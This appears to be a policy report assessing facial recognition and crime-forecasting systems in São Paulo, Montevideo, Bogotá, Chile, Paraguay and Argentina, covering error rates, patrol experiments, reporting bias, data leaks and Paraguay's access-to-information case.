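In the second period, 200 of those arrested, or one in six, were wanted for homicide, femicide, rape, robbery or robbery resulting in death. The city also found 63 missing people, up from 39 in the previous six months. Of the 63 people, 23 returned to their families. The other 40 went to a police station to close the case, a procedure the city uses for people who are well and do not want to go home. By November 2026, the total number of missing people found had reached 300, according to the Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa ajuda GCM a localizar 300 pessoas desaparecidas na capital*.

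The city also says that 91% of residents approve of the program (Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Jornal francês Le Monde projeta tecnologia do Smart Sampa em cenário internacional*). This approval gives politicians a good reason to keep the program, but residents can hardly judge its error rate because the city does not publish the number of alerts.

Outside the monitoring centre, an electronic panel called the Prisômetro displays a running total of arrests. A critic told Brasil de Fato that the panel was political marketing, while the city called it a form of transparency. The panel would be more transparent if it also displayed the number of people released.

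Amarilis Costa, who co-wrote the critical study, told AFP that the city presents Smart Sampa as a solution to crime but uses it for "civil control". That is a little harsh, since the child-support arrests carry out judges' orders and may help families get money they are owed. But the city should not use them as evidence that it is fighting violent crime. It listed child support separately in its table of invalid warrants, so it could have done the same in its table of arrests.

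More cameras have not produced many more arrests of fugitives. Between the two periods, the watch list more than doubled and the network grew by tens of thousands of cameras, but arrests rose by only 4%. Arrests seem to have slowed since then. The total reached 3,629 by about October 2026, according to Prefeitura de São Paulo's *Smart Sampa já mandou 3.629 foragidos de volta à prisão*. Subtracting the 2,351 arrests in the two reports leaves at most 1,278 in the following eleven months, or about 116 a month, down from 200 a month in the second period. The city had 50,000 cameras by then. Perhaps it had already caught the fugitives who were easiest to find, or the new cameras were in places that few fugitives visited.

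The same page credits Smart Sampa with helping the police make 6,850 arrests of people caught in the act, which outnumber the arrests of fugitives. An operator watching ordinary video can spot a robbery without facial recognition, so these arrests are evidence that the cameras help, but not necessarily that face matching does.

The program costs about US$2 million a month to run, AFP reported, or roughly US$10,000 for each fugitive arrested in the second period. The second figure overstates the cost of catching a fugitive, because the money also pays for the cameras' other uses. In those six months, the cameras helped the police seize 703 vehicles, and the city answered 407 requests from police investigators.

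#### Robberies

The city told AFP that robberies fell by nearly 15% in 2025. As in Bahia and Rio, a year-to-year change does not show what effect the cameras had. Researchers could compare districts that gained many cameras that year with similar ones that gained few, accounting for any extra patrols introduced with the cameras.

Even a clear fall in robberies in the districts with more cameras would not show that facial recognition had caused it, because visible cameras might deter robbers whether or not the software recognises anyone. To measure the effect of facial recognition, the city would have to switch it on at only some camera sites, ideally chosen at random.

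### Searches and leaks outside the reports

The reports count mistakes about fugitives but don't cover whether anyone has used the system to look for people they had no right to search for. Morando showed an AFP reporter how easy a search can be by uploading a photograph of himself. Within seconds, the system produced images of him in various parts of the city.

Smart Sampa's impact assessment allows the city to keep images and biometric data for up to 30 days, and longer if an authority requests them. During that time, someone with access could potentially trace where an ordinary resident had been. This retention rule is hard to reconcile with the city's statement that Smart Sampa stores no personal data except images of people who are wanted or missing.

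The city says that it uses facial recognition to help investigators identify suspects. This can be legitimate, such as when police are looking for a murder suspect who does not yet have a warrant. But the city does not say how many of the investigators' 407 requests involved a face search or what legal authority they had. It could start by publishing the number of searches and the reason for each kind. An outside inspector would also need the search log.

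The impact assessment rated security failures that could give outsiders access to personal data as a high risk. Grandi (2026) reported in *Prefeitura de SP investiga vazamento de câmeras do Smart Sampa* that data on 58,000 cameras leaked in October 2026 and that the city suspended an employee. Lima (2026) reported in *Prefeitura afasta funcionário após vazamento de dados do Smart Sampa* that the city denied any security failings and investigated the employee's conduct.

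News of a second breach came two weeks later. Antonelli (2026) reported in *Segunda brecha em um mês expõe 17 mil câmeras no Smart Sampa* that for five days anyone could have opened 17,000 cameras belonging to partner companies without a password. The city opened another investigation, which Alves (2026) reported the same day in *Prefeitura de SP abre investigação sobre vazamento de dados sigilosos*. By 13 November the police had begun their own inquiry into restricted data that had been open on the internet for about 11 months, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Polícia de SP abre inquérito para investigar falhas no Smart Sampa* (2026).

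The city's first explanation, that a dishonest employee leaked the data, is much less convincing for cameras that needed no password, although it was plausible because an employee can leak data even from a well-protected system. The breach also showed that connecting so many private cameras is risky, because the city has to secure equipment it does not own.

The program's website still listed only two transparency reports in October 2026. A third report, covering the six months to May 2026, would have shown whether mismatches kept rising as the network grew.

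## Montevideo and Bogotá: tests of crime forecasting

The way the Brazilian cities installed their cameras makes it hard to tell whether the cameras reduced crime. Montevideo and Bogotá have better evidence, but it is about crime forecasting and police patrols rather than cameras. A forecast can pick the wrong streets, and even if it picks the right ones, patrols there may only move crime to nearby streets.

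### PredPol against the police's own maps

In late 2013, Uruguay's interior ministry licensed PredPol, according to Eticas Foundation, which studies the social effects of algorithms. PredPol is a US product that forecasts crime from the type, place and time of past crimes. The Montevideo police were also training their own crime analysts, so in 2015 they compared the software with the analysts. About half of the city's 25 precincts sent patrols to places that PredPol predicted, and the others sent them to places that the analysts had marked on maps of past crime.

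*¿Cómo evitar el delito urbano?* (2018), a book by the Ministerio del Interior and the Banco Interamericano de Desarrollo, which supported the ministry's police reform, lists three groups that evaluated the comparison: the ministry's monitoring division, the police analysts, and two outside academics, Galiani and Jaitman, who studied it as a randomised experiment. The outsiders' involvement matters because the analysts were judging their own competitor.

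Ricardo Fraiman, a ministry official, explained the two methods in a slide presentation, CAF's *Patrullaje inteligente basado en evidencia* (2015). PredPol chose ten small boxes in each precinct and replaced them every eight hours. The analysts drew heat maps, updated them monthly and could mark as many places as they liked. In both groups, patrol cars were supposed to rotate between the marked places, staying 10 to 15 minutes in each. Officers had to spend at least 30% of their time between emergency calls in these places, and the ministry checked this with the GPS in their radios.

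The evaluators found no significant difference between the two methods. Fraiman called this "predictive parity" and reported that robberies had followed a similar trend in both groups. Neither method reduced crime overall.

The comparison is weak evidence that PredPol and the analysts' method are equally good. With only 25 precincts, it could easily have missed a moderate difference. The groups also differed somewhat, because precinct 25, which used PredPol, received extra policing and other reforms at the same time. Fraiman's slides list precinct 11 in both groups. At first the analysts marked whole census areas, some covering thousands of square metres, so cars could log more time in them than in PredPol's small boxes. The analysts later switched to squares of 100 by 100 metres and then to single stretches of street.

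The biggest problem was that officers were often too busy answering emergency calls to reach their patrol targets. If patrols seldom follow either forecast, researchers cannot tell from crime figures which forecast is better.

Fraiman reported that crime fell significantly when patrols met their targets. But officers have the most time to patrol on quiet shifts, so low crime may have partly caused the extra patrols rather than resulted from them. A smaller trial in precinct 25 in June and July 2015 could avoid this problem. For each shift, the police randomly chose five of PredPol's ten boxes to receive priority, so the other five could serve as a fair comparison. Fraiman did not report that trial's results separately.

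The ministry preferred the maps mainly because they were more practical. It calculated that PredPol would produce 273,750 predictions a year (ten boxes for each of three daily shifts in 25 precincts), compared with a single annual map from the analysts. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it counts each box as a prediction but the whole map as one. Still, commanders can plan staffing much more easily around a map that stays the same for months than around boxes that move three times a day. A police force also has little reason to pay for software that does no better than maps made from its own records.

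### What the PADO patrols achieved

In April 2016 the ministry launched the Programa de Alta Dedicación Operativa (PADO), whose officers only patrolled robbery hot spots and did not answer emergency calls, which had undermined the 2015 comparison. Groups of two or three officers walked 120 short stretches of street, at first from 5 p.m. to 1 a.m., when robberies were most common. These stretches made up less than 1% of the city's area but had 23% of its robberies in 2015. Analysts chose them from a map of that year's robberies, and senior officers then adjusted the list.

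Chainey, Serrano-Berthet and Veneri published an evaluation of PADO in 2021. According to CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's register of program evaluations, they compared monthly robbery counts from 2013 to 2016 for 1,385 street segments and junctions that PADO covered with counts for 37,915 others more than 300 metres away. They subtracted the change in the comparison group from the change in the PADO group to remove any rise or fall that affected the whole city. Robberies in the PADO group fell by 23.1% relative to the comparison group, and the researchers found no significant displacement to nearby streets or the rest of the city.

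Politicians claimed much larger reductions. In the 2018 book, the interior minister, Eduardo Bonomi, wrote that in 2016 robberies fell by 40% in the neighbourhoods with PADO patrols and by up to 60% on the patrolled streets. His figures have no comparison group, so they include falls that would have happened anyway. A corner chosen for patrols after an unusually bad year will tend to have fewer robberies the next year, with or without police, because of regression to the mean.

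Some of this effect may remain in the 23%, because the comparison streets were not chosen for having had a bad year. Most had very few robberies. Across the city, about 85% of street segments and half of the junctions had none recorded in four years. The evaluators also had ties to the program. Serrano-Berthet worked for the development bank, Veneri was a consultant to it, and Chainey had taught Montevideo police officers. CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a US research centre's collection of policing studies, rates the evaluation as moderately rigorous and the patrols as effective.

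Cabrera, Cid and Veneri (2026) reached almost the same figure by a different method in *Hot Spots, Patrolling Intensity, and Robberies*. They divided the city into 200-by-200-metre squares and used GPS records from 2015 to 2018 to measure where officers actually were. PADO's map had ten major versions in that time, so they could compare squares that had just joined the program with squares still outside it. In the four weeks after joining, police presence rose by 48% and robberies fell by 23%.

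Robberies in the two groups had followed similar trends during the four weeks before the change. That makes regression to the mean a less likely explanation, although the police could still have chosen squares because robberies there had been unusually high before those four weeks. Veneri worked on both evaluations, so they are not fully independent.

Cabrera and colleagues found no detectable rise in robberies in the squares next to newly patrolled ones. Their best estimate was a very small fall, but the margin of error allows for some displacement. At the upper end of the 95% range, the 711 neighbouring squares in their 2018 sample would have had about 14 extra robberies a week. That would have cancelled roughly half of the patrols' benefit, which was about 26 fewer robberies a week in the 255 patrolled squares. The researchers did not measure displacement beyond the neighbouring squares.

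Neither evaluation tested prediction, because analysts chose all the PADO locations from past robberies. To test it, the ministry would have had to let forecasting software choose some of the locations. The two studies do support the conclusion that officers who stay near high-robbery corners at the right times can reduce robberies there. That effect may partly depend on PADO's extra pay, close monitoring and use of volunteer officers, which Cabrera and colleagues could not separate from the additional patrol time.

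#### The rise in robberies after 2017

Robberies and thefts rose suddenly in late 2017, while PADO was still running. *When the law changes* (Chainey and Estévez Soto, 2022) examined three possible explanations. The patrols might have stopped working, officers might have recorded more crimes because they had new tablets, or a new criminal procedure might have changed how courts and police dealt with offenders.

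In the data that Cabrera and colleagues used, robberies rose by about 50% from 2017 to 2018. But robberies fell clearly, relative to the rest of the city, in the squares that joined PADO in 2018. This suggests that the patrols still reduced robberies in at least some places while the citywide total rose. The estimate for 2017 is too imprecise to tell whether the patrols worked that year.

CrimeSolutions lists PADO as "Not Active", so the program seems to have ended since then. Reported robberies in Uruguay fell by 43% between 2019 and 2024, from 30,640 to 17,480, according to Ministerio del Interior (2025). These national totals cannot show whether PADO, or its end, contributed to the fall.

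### When victims do not report crimes

If the tablets lead officers to record more of the crime that already happens, any forecasting software that relies on police records will register a rise in crime. It will also register more crime in parts of a city where victims report more often, even if crime is no more common there.

Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes. Victims report 60% of them in the first district and 20% in the second, so the police database contains 60 crimes in one and 20 in the other. A model trained on that database would rate the first district three times as dangerous as the second.

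The error grows when police can patrol only the top-ranked places. If they can patrol just one of the two districts, the first will get all the patrols. Even if the second district rose to 250 crimes, victims would report only 50 of them, and it would still rank below the first.

*Efficient allocation of law enforcement resources using predictive police patrolling* (Dulce, Ramirez and Riascos, 2018) describes the deployment in Bogotá of a forecasting model meant to help the city allocate its police. The model uses the earthquake-style method. Dulce and colleagues write that a simpler version of this method had predicted Bogotá's crime better than ordinary density maps, but Akpinar and colleagues, citing what appears to be an earlier version of the same study, report that density maps did best. It is therefore unclear whether the earthquake-style method was an improvement on density maps.

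#### Simulating Bogotá

Researchers cannot measure this bias with police records alone, because those records leave out unreported crimes. So Akpinar and colleagues simulated a city in which they knew about every crime. They based it on a survey by Bogotá's chamber of commerce covering the first half of 2014. The survey asked roughly 10,000 residents of the city's 19 urban districts whether they had been victims of a crime that year and whether they had reported it. Across districts, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims, and 13% to 33% of victims had reported the crime.

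The simulation first generated six years of crimes across a map of Bogotá, with each district's total matching its population and its share of victims. To save computing time, the researchers reduced the population to one-fortieth. They then randomly marked each crime as reported or unreported, using the district's reporting rate. In Usaquén, for example, each crime had a 13% chance of entering the police database.

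The researchers trained one forecasting model on all the crimes and another on only the reported ones. Each day for about six months, each model predicted which 50 map cells would have the most crime. Each cell was one square kilometre, and 50 cells covered about 6% of the city. The researchers ran the simulation 50 times and compared the predictions with the true hot spots.

The model trained on all crimes marked about the right number of cells as hot spots in every district. The model trained on reported crimes marked only 20.4% of the correct number in Usaquén, but 126.1% in Kennedy, where victims report more often. The table shows how this happened in four districts. Its last column gives the lowest level of actual crime, in simulated crimes per cell per day, at which the model trained on reported crimes typically marked a cell as a hot spot.

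| District | Victims per 1,000 residents | Share who reported | Reporting victims per 1,000 residents | Crime needed to become a hot spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 180 | 13% | 23 | 0.62 |
| Rafael Uribe Uribe | 120 | 15% | 18 | 0.73 |
| Puente Aranda | 140 | 32% | 45 | 0.32 |
| Kennedy | 130 | 28% | 36 | 0.27 |

Usaquén had more crime victims per resident than Kennedy but fewer who went to the police. A cell in Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much crime as one in Kennedy to become a hot spot. With complete data, this threshold was about 0.5 in all the districts that regularly had hot spots.

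A simple moving average of past crimes produced similar errors, so the fault lies in the data rather than in one model. Montevideo's analysts also worked from reported crimes, so their maps would have the same weakness. The 2015 comparison could not have revealed this weakness because both methods relied on the same kind of records.

#### Why a simple correction fails

If police know the reporting rates, they can estimate total crime by dividing each district's reported crimes by its rate. In the two-district example, 60 divided by 0.6 and 20 divided by 0.2 both give 100, the actual number of crimes in each district.

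Akpinar and colleagues tried this correction, which brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but the model often picked the wrong cells within a district. At a reporting rate of 13%, each reported crime stands for almost eight actual ones. If one victim in a cell happens to report a crime and nobody in the next cell does, a simple corrected count shows about eight crimes in the first cell and none in the second, even if both had the same number.

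To place patrols correctly, the police would need a reporting rate for every cell, which would require separate surveys in hundreds of small areas. Even district rates can be unreliable because they can rest on so few victims. If the chamber of commerce had spread its interviews evenly, it would have reached about 530 people in each district. In Suba, where 5% were victims, that would mean about 26 victims, of whom about five reported the crime. The survey also recorded where people lived rather than where the crime took place, so a theft on the way to work would count towards the wrong district.

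These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but the basic result does not depend on them. The researchers also made the forecasting task easier than it would be in practice by using a model that closely resembled the process that generated the crimes. They left out the effects of the patrols, which might deter crime or encourage more people to report it.

The Bogotá survey does not show that this bias always takes police away from poor districts. Usaquén, with the lowest reporting rate, is one of the city's richest districts, although it also contains poor neighbourhoods. Ciudad Bolívar, one of the poorest, had a rate of 17%, also below average. The districts that received too many hot spots included Antonio Nariño, which is middle-class, and Kennedy, which is mostly working-class and poor. Other cities may have a clearer divide between rich and poor.

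The bias also limits what the Baltimore simulation can show about fairness. Semsar and colleagues found that forecasting software was fairer than ordinary crime maps over the simulated period, but they assumed that people in every neighbourhood report crime at the same rate. They acknowledge that different rates would affect their results.

*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (November 2026) presents a method that could help police decide where to look for unreported crime. It uses crime records to find areas that resemble each other, then checks whether an area's reporting pattern differs from that of its peers. A difference could be a reason to survey the area, though it does not prove that crimes went unreported. The method would probably miss a group of similar areas where hardly anyone reports crime, because each would look normal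 beside the others.

### Bogotá's patrol experiment

Even a perfect forecast is only useful if patrols reduce crime in the places it identifies. Bogotá's government tested this effect in a 2016 experiment, described in *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019). The city and the researchers chose 1,919 streets with security problems and randomly assigned 756 of them to receive nearly double the usual patrol time for eight months. Officers increased their time on these streets by 77 minutes a day, from the usual 92. The city also assigned 201 streets to better lighting and cleaning, and 75 of these received the extra patrols as well.

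The city hired no additional police. Officers typically had about 130 streets to cover and spent more time on two of them, so the others lost little patrol time. The researchers confirmed this with GPS records.

Random assignment removes the problem that complicates the Montevideo studies, because the streets with extra patrols were no more likely than the others to improve on their own. The researchers also surveyed about 24,000 people to check whether the patrols changed how often victims reported crimes, since increased reporting could make a successful program look like a failure. The survey suggested that the patrols had not increased reporting.

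To measure displacement, the researchers grouped streets by whether the nearest treated street was within 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres away, or further. Streets near each other tended to fall into the same group, so standard statistical tests would have overstated how certain the results were. The researchers instead repeated the random assignment many times on a computer to see how often chance alone would produce a result as large as theirs.

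On the treated streets, the patrols and city services together prevented about 100 reported crimes in eight months, too few to distinguish from chance. Crime seemed to increase on nearby streets, so the best estimate for the whole city was an increase of about 800 crimes, or 2%, which could also be due to chance. But the results appear to rule out a citywide fall of more than 2% or 3%, which is disappointing for a policy that the mayor had put first in his election platform.

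The increase came from property crime. Blattman and colleagues estimated that there were 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones across the city. Neither change was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. They suggest that a thief who sees a police officer can go to another street, whereas someone about to commit a violent crime in anger may calm down. They also report fewer homicides and sexual crimes, but they give the fall as 5% in the abstract and 1% in the main text, so this finding needs more support.

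CEBCP rates the experiment as very rigorous and its effects as mixed. Streets that received both patrols and city services had 57% fewer reported crimes, but there were only 75 of these streets, they had more crime to begin with, and the result did not hold under other methods of analysis.

#### Why the two cities seem to disagree

The results on the patrolled streets may be more alike than they first appear. Extra patrols on Bogotá's high-crime streets were estimated to reduce crime by about 25%, close to Montevideo's 23%. But the Bogotá estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant, and it covered all reported crime, whereas the Montevideo studies measured robbery.

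The Montevideo and Bogotá results differ mainly on displacement. The best estimate for Bogotá implies roughly one extra crime for every 90 nearby streets over eight months. That effect is too small to notice on a single street, but it adds up across almost 78,000 of them. The Montevideo study covered a few hundred neighbouring squares, too few to detect an effect that small. Offenders may also have behaved differently in the two cities, or PADO's officers on foot may have been harder to avoid than Bogotá's regular patrols.

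A review of 65 studies, described in EGAP's *Hot Spots & Place-Based Policing*, found that hot-spot patrols slightly reduce crime on the patrolled streets and nearby. Only four of those studies came from the Global South, where results are less clear.

For a city deciding whether to buy forecasting software, displacement matters as much as accuracy. Software that correctly identifies the streets with the most crime would still bring little benefit if patrols moved most of that crime elsewhere. The city can only tell whether this has happened by measuring crime well beyond the patrolled streets.

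### Chile's forecasting system

Chile has used crime forecasting on a larger scale. Its Urban Crime Prediction System began in June 2016 and directs preventive patrols for 58 police stations around the country. The University of Chile developed it with the Carabineros, the national uniformed police, according to *Urban Crime Prediction System* (2022), a study by the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales.

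Josefina Buschmann's study covers how the system was designed, used and evaluated, but it is not a field trial like those in Montevideo and Bogotá. Buschmann found a lack of transparency and audits, and warned that the data the system collects and the way it handles them could reproduce discriminatory practices, according to a summary by Derechos Digitales. Those are good reasons to inspect the system, but they do not show whether its forecasts are better than an ordinary map or whether crime falls where officers follow them.

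The Carabineros could answer both questions with a better version of Montevideo's 2015 comparison, using more than twice as many stations. Some stations could keep using the forecasts, others could use maps of past crime, and a third group could patrol as usual. GPS records would show whether officers went where they were supposed to. Victim surveys before and after the trial would help separate changes in crime from changes in reporting. Argentina's national government, which also plans to predict crime with AI, could run the same kind of trial before using its system nationwide.

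## Paraguay: secrecy and the complaint to the Inter-American Commission

In Paraguay, the public does not know how often police facial recognition makes mistakes, which databases it searches, or whether anyone assessed its risks. Maricarmen Sequera, the lawyer who heads the digital rights group TEDIC, asked the interior ministry these questions in April 2019. After more than six years in the courts without answers, she took the dispute to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights.

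### How the state bought the cameras

In 2018 the police, the interior ministry and the telecommunications regulator, CONATEL, announced a new system of 154 cameras, 44 of them with facial recognition, for the capital Asunción and its suburbs. In the complaint, *Acceso a la información sobre tecnologías de vigilancia estatal* (2026), the lawyer Federico Legal traces the money to the Universal Service Fund. Telecommunications companies pay into this fund to bring affordable services to rural areas and poorer people. CONATEL published the tenders on its own website but not on the national procurement site, where people would normally look for them.

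In 2018 the company TSV del Paraguay won a contract worth 18.7 billion guaraníes (about US$3.3 million) to extend the 911 police emergency system to five cities outside the capital. One of them, Encarnación, got facial recognition cameras. A 2019 contract required TSV to integrate facial recognition into the data systems of emergency centres in six cities. In 2020 another company, Proseco, won a contract for 50 ordinary cameras and three with facial recognition in greater Asunción. A 2024 law authorised the technology at sports grounds.

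According to Legal, an April 2021 installation report places some of Proseco's cameras at the governing party's headquarters, which suggests that the police used them to watch protesters. The location is weak evidence, because the police might also have wanted to protect the building. Legal does not specify whether any of the three facial recognition cameras were there.

During protests over the pandemic in March 2021, a police spokesperson said that 911 recordings showed "the same group of people" on every day with incidents. *Not with my face*, a report for TEDIC (Galeano, Paciello and Gómez Berniga, 2024), treats this as profiling of protesters, presumably without a court order. Officers can recognise people by watching ordinary video, so the statement does not prove that they used facial recognition, but the search logs could show whether they did.

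### What TEDIC found by other means

In August and September 2023, Galeano and colleagues sent more than 40 information requests to 35 state institutions. They also searched procurement sites and news reports, and found that municipalities, departmental governments and other bodies were paying for cameras that the police used, with no clear rule on who was responsible for the equipment or the data. According to TEDIC's accompanying article, *Not with my face*, some purchases were hard to find because officials had labelled them "office" or "educational" equipment.

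The researchers describe the program's results as ambiguous. They found poor records of stolen and lost cameras and cite a 2021 press report that only 60% of all cameras in the 911 system worked. Broken cameras produce no arrests or false alerts, so even a count of arrests would be hard to interpret without knowing how many cameras were working.

Galeano and colleagues also found that the police use software made by Intelligent Security Systems. In the Brazilian state of Paraná, a public technology company and a university tested this supplier's software and found ethnic bias. They may have tested a different version or setting, so their result does not show the error rate in Asunción, but it is a good reason for the Paraguayan police to run their own test.

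### The request and the refusal

Sequera filed her request on 8 April 2019. According to the first court's ruling (Poder Judicial, 2019), she cited news reports that the police had launched the system in July 2018. She mainly asked for a description of the technology, the rules for using it and handling personal data, a map of the cameras, and the places where the system would expand.

Eleven more detailed questions followed, on the system's purpose, the data it collected, who ran the database, which agencies and companies had access, the software licence, any impact assessment, the databases it searched, its error rates, supervision, and how long the police kept the data. The answers would have helped outsiders investigate all the failures found in Buenos Aires, because error rates bear on false alerts, the source databases on record errors, and the access rules on unauthorised searches.

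On 24 April a police legal adviser recommended refusing most of the request. The adviser argued that disclosure would help criminals attack the system, much like publishing the plans of a prison. The ministry adopted this view two days later, and the police commander issued a similar refusal on 30 April. Neither disclosed what the system was for. They answered only the points about the technology and its expansion, with links to CONATEL's tender documents, which showed which cities would get the system next.

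Under Paraguay's access law, information is secret only if a law expressly makes it so. The ministry quoted this rule but named no law that made the requested information secret. The police cited an article of the 911 system law under which the system's director may release information from its records only on a judge's order. The article aims to protect the safety of 911 users, so it fits emergency calls and recordings much better than error rates. Sequera next asked a judge to order disclosure, which the article allows.

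### Six years in court

Paraguay has no independent agency that reviews refusals, so Sequera had to sue, which she did on 22 July 2019. The state's lawyer added that the National Defence Council had discussed the camera system and that its deliberations are secret. This secrecy may protect the minutes of a meeting, but a rule that covered every fact the council had discussed would be very broad.

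The judge rejected the case on 1 August. The judge acknowledged that the ministry had not identified a law making the information secret, but held that disclosure could harm the state if criminals obtained the information. An appeal court upheld the decision on 28 August, but on the ground that Sequera had not shown urgency or serious personal harm.

Those are conditions for an ordinary amparo, and the access law does not require them. Because that law sets out no court procedure, the Supreme Court had told judges to use the amparo procedure in these cases. The appeal court had applied the conditions as well as the procedure.

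The Supreme Court agreed to hear Sequera's challenge in October 2020 and annulled the appeal ruling on 7 August 2024. Corte Suprema de Justicia's *Acción de inconstitucionalidad promovida por Maricarmen Sequera Buzarquis* (2024) holds that a procedural rule cannot override the law that lets anyone request public information without giving a reason. The court sent the case to another appeal chamber without deciding whether the information was secret. In *Landmark court ruling in Paraguay on access to information*, TEDIC welcomed this as a new chance to win.

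On 17 December 2025 the new chamber upheld the original decision, reasoning that criminals could plan better if they knew where the cameras were. In its view, the rights to life and free movement protected many people, while the right to information concerned only Sequera. That comparison is unconvincing because everyone who walks past the cameras has an interest in how often they make mistakes. The judges also criticised her for not explaining what she would do with the information, although the Supreme Court had just confirmed that she did not have to.

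### The complaint

On 19 June 2026, Legal and three organisations filed the complaint on Sequera's behalf. The organisations were TEDIC, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, and the Center for Justice and International Law (CEJIL), which brings human rights cases in the Americas. They argue that Paraguay violated four articles of the American Convention on Human Rights:

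- Article 13, on freedom of expression, which includes access to public information
- Article 11, on privacy
- Article 8, on fair proceedings, because the decisions lacked adequate reasons and took too long
- Article 25, on effective protection by the courts

According to EFF, the complaint asks for the information itself and for two permanent changes: public bodies would have to publish how they buy, pay for and use surveillance technology, and assess its effects on human rights before buying it. The second change would help even if the 2019 answers were out of date by the time they arrived.

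The Commission must first decide whether it can accept the case. Applicants must normally exhaust the remedies in their own country and file within six months of learning of the final decision. Sequera's side received the last ruling on 19 December 2025 and filed exactly six months later. Paraguay might object that she could have challenged that ruling in the Supreme Court again. Legal argues that she had already tried every available level and that a remedy has to work in practice. The Convention also makes an exception for unjustified delay.

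If the Commission accepts the case, it hears both sides and can help them reach a settlement. If it finds a violation, it can recommend that Paraguay release the information, compensate Sequera and change its rules. It cannot compel Paraguay to do so, but it can refer the case to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are binding.

The process has no fixed end date and can be slow. *Claude Reyes v. Chile*, the court's leading case on access to public information, took about eight years from the petition in 1998 to the judgment in 2006. *CAJAR v. Colombia*, the most relevant case on surveillance data, took about 22 years, from 2001 to 2023. If Sequera's case took even eight years, the judgment would come in 2034, fifteen years after her request.

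### The precedent of CAJAR v. Colombia

CAJAR is a Colombian collective of human rights lawyers. The country's intelligence agencies had spied on its members for years. In its judgment of 18 October 2023, the court recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which lets people find out what data others hold about them and control its use. It based this right on the Convention's articles on privacy and access to information.

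As Legal summarises the judgment, people need effective ways to learn what data the authorities hold about them and how the authorities obtained it, and to have it corrected, updated or, where the law allows, deleted. The authorities need rules on collecting, keeping and sharing personal data. The state can restrict access for security reasons, but it cannot withhold everything it labels as national security, and the law must define specific categories of secret information.

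CAJAR's members wanted to know what the state had collected about them, whereas Sequera asked how a whole system worked. Her claim therefore rests more directly on *Claude Reyes*, which established that people can request information held by the state without showing a personal interest. Under that judgment, any restriction on access must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim and be necessary in a democratic society.

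*CAJAR* still strengthens her case. People cannot ask for their data to be corrected or deleted if they do not know which agency holds it or for how long. The judgment also rejects blanket secrecy, which is a serious problem for Paraguay because its authorities gave the same general security grounds for refusing to answer questions about camera positions and error rates.

### Which answers could help offenders

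The state has a good argument for withholding the camera map. People can see a camera in the street, but they may not be able to tell whether it recognises faces. The original system had only 44 such cameras, so a wanted person with an exact map could plan a route around them. A map would also help thieves and vandals. The City of Buenos Aires has refused to publish its camera locations too. Technical details of how agencies connect to the database could help hackers.

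Sequera's other questions carry much less risk. The table considers the items that the authorities refused and suggests what they could have released.

| Item requested | Could it help offenders? | What the state could release |
|---|---|---|
| Exact camera positions | Yes | Number of cameras in each district |
| Operating rules and data handling | Some technical details could | Rules on searches, alerts and data |
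| Agencies and companies with access | Connection details could | Their names and legal authority |
| Databases searched | Very unlikely | Names of the databases, but not of the people in them |
| Software licence | Security settings could | Terms on data use and audits |
| Impact assessment | Details of security weaknesses could | The rest of the assessment |
| Error rates | No | Overall rates and rates for each group |
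| Purpose, data collected and office in charge | No | Full answers |
| Supervision rules | No | Full answer |
| How long the police keep data | Very unlikely | Full answer |

A fugitive who learns that the software misses one wanted person in ten still does not know how to evade it. Details of which disguises or camera angles defeat the software would be more useful to offenders, so the police could withhold those pages of a test report and publish the error rates. São Paulo already publishes its similarity threshold, an impact assessment and how long it keeps data.

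The legal basis has to be public too, because people cannot challenge an unlawful search if they do not know the rules. According to Legal, the Commission considers that states should at least publish the legal framework for surveillance, the procedures for authorising it, the rules on storing and destroying data, the agencies involved and statistics on its use.

The state could argue that harmless answers might become dangerous in combination. For example, purchase records and installation reports might together reveal where the cameras are. A judge could examine the documents in private and remove the risky details, but none of the courts did this, and the final ruling was mainly about the map.

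Answering some of the questions may not require releasing a document. Sequera asked whether the authorities had assessed the system's effects on human rights and, if not, why. If they had made no assessment, disclosing that would not help anyone avoid a camera.

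## Argentina's national AI unit and Colombia's Clearview contracts

Argentina's security ministry and Colombia's national police have bought AI tools that do much more than search for fugitives. The public knows about these tools mainly from purchase records and press reports, which can show what an agency bought and how much it paid, but seldom how officers use the tools.

### Argentina's AI unit

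In July 2024 Argentina's security ministry created the Unidad de Inteligencia Artificial Aplicada a la Seguridad (UIAAS), a national unit for using AI against crime. It belongs to the ministry's cybercrime directorate, and its staff come from the federal police and security forces. According to Amnesty International's *Sensing the Surveillance State* (2026), published in Spanish as *Estado de vigilancia*, the unit's tasks include predicting crimes from past crime data, monitoring social media and websites, recognising faces, analysing live video and processing information for criminal investigations. The resolution that created the unit does not mention outside oversight or an impact assessment.

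Little is known about what the unit has done. In May 2025, Amnesty International asked the ministry about the unit's rules, budget and activities. The ministry replied that it was still drafting the rules and was reviewing the unit's structure with the security forces. Asked again in December, it said that four of the five federal forces had no active systems or records relating to the unit. That answer did not cover the Federal Police, which runs the face searches the ministry has acknowledged. The unit may be largely inactive, or the Federal Police and the ministry may be doing its work themselves. The unit's staff numbers and budget are still not public.

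The researchers also found no detailed information on any purchase of forecasting software. They want Argentina to ban such software because it could create a feedback loop, in which heavy patrols in a district lead to more arrests, and the arrest data then leads the software to send even more patrols there. This objection is stronger if the software uses arrests and drug seizures, which depend heavily on where officers go, than if it uses reports of stolen cars, which depend on it much less. The resolution mentions only "historical crime data", so nobody outside the ministry can tell how serious the problem would be. In 2017 the ministry ran a program of hot-spot patrols based on past crime, without AI, which could serve as the comparison in a trial of any new software.

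### What the purchase records show

Amnesty International searched the procurement websites of the national government and the City of Buenos Aires for the two years from December 2023. It chose 11 of the purchases it found, five by the national government and six by the City, to show the range of technology. The totals are therefore minimums, and they exclude any secret purchases.

The five national purchases cost about US$1.2 million, three-quarters of it for drones and their ground stations. The ministry paid US$239,013 for Maltego, a program that gathers data from more than 100 open sources and maps links between people. It paid US$33,500, less than 3% of the total, for a one-year licence for Clearview AI, a US face search service. Clearview can search for far more people than the drones can film, so spending is a poor measure of how many people surveillance can reach.

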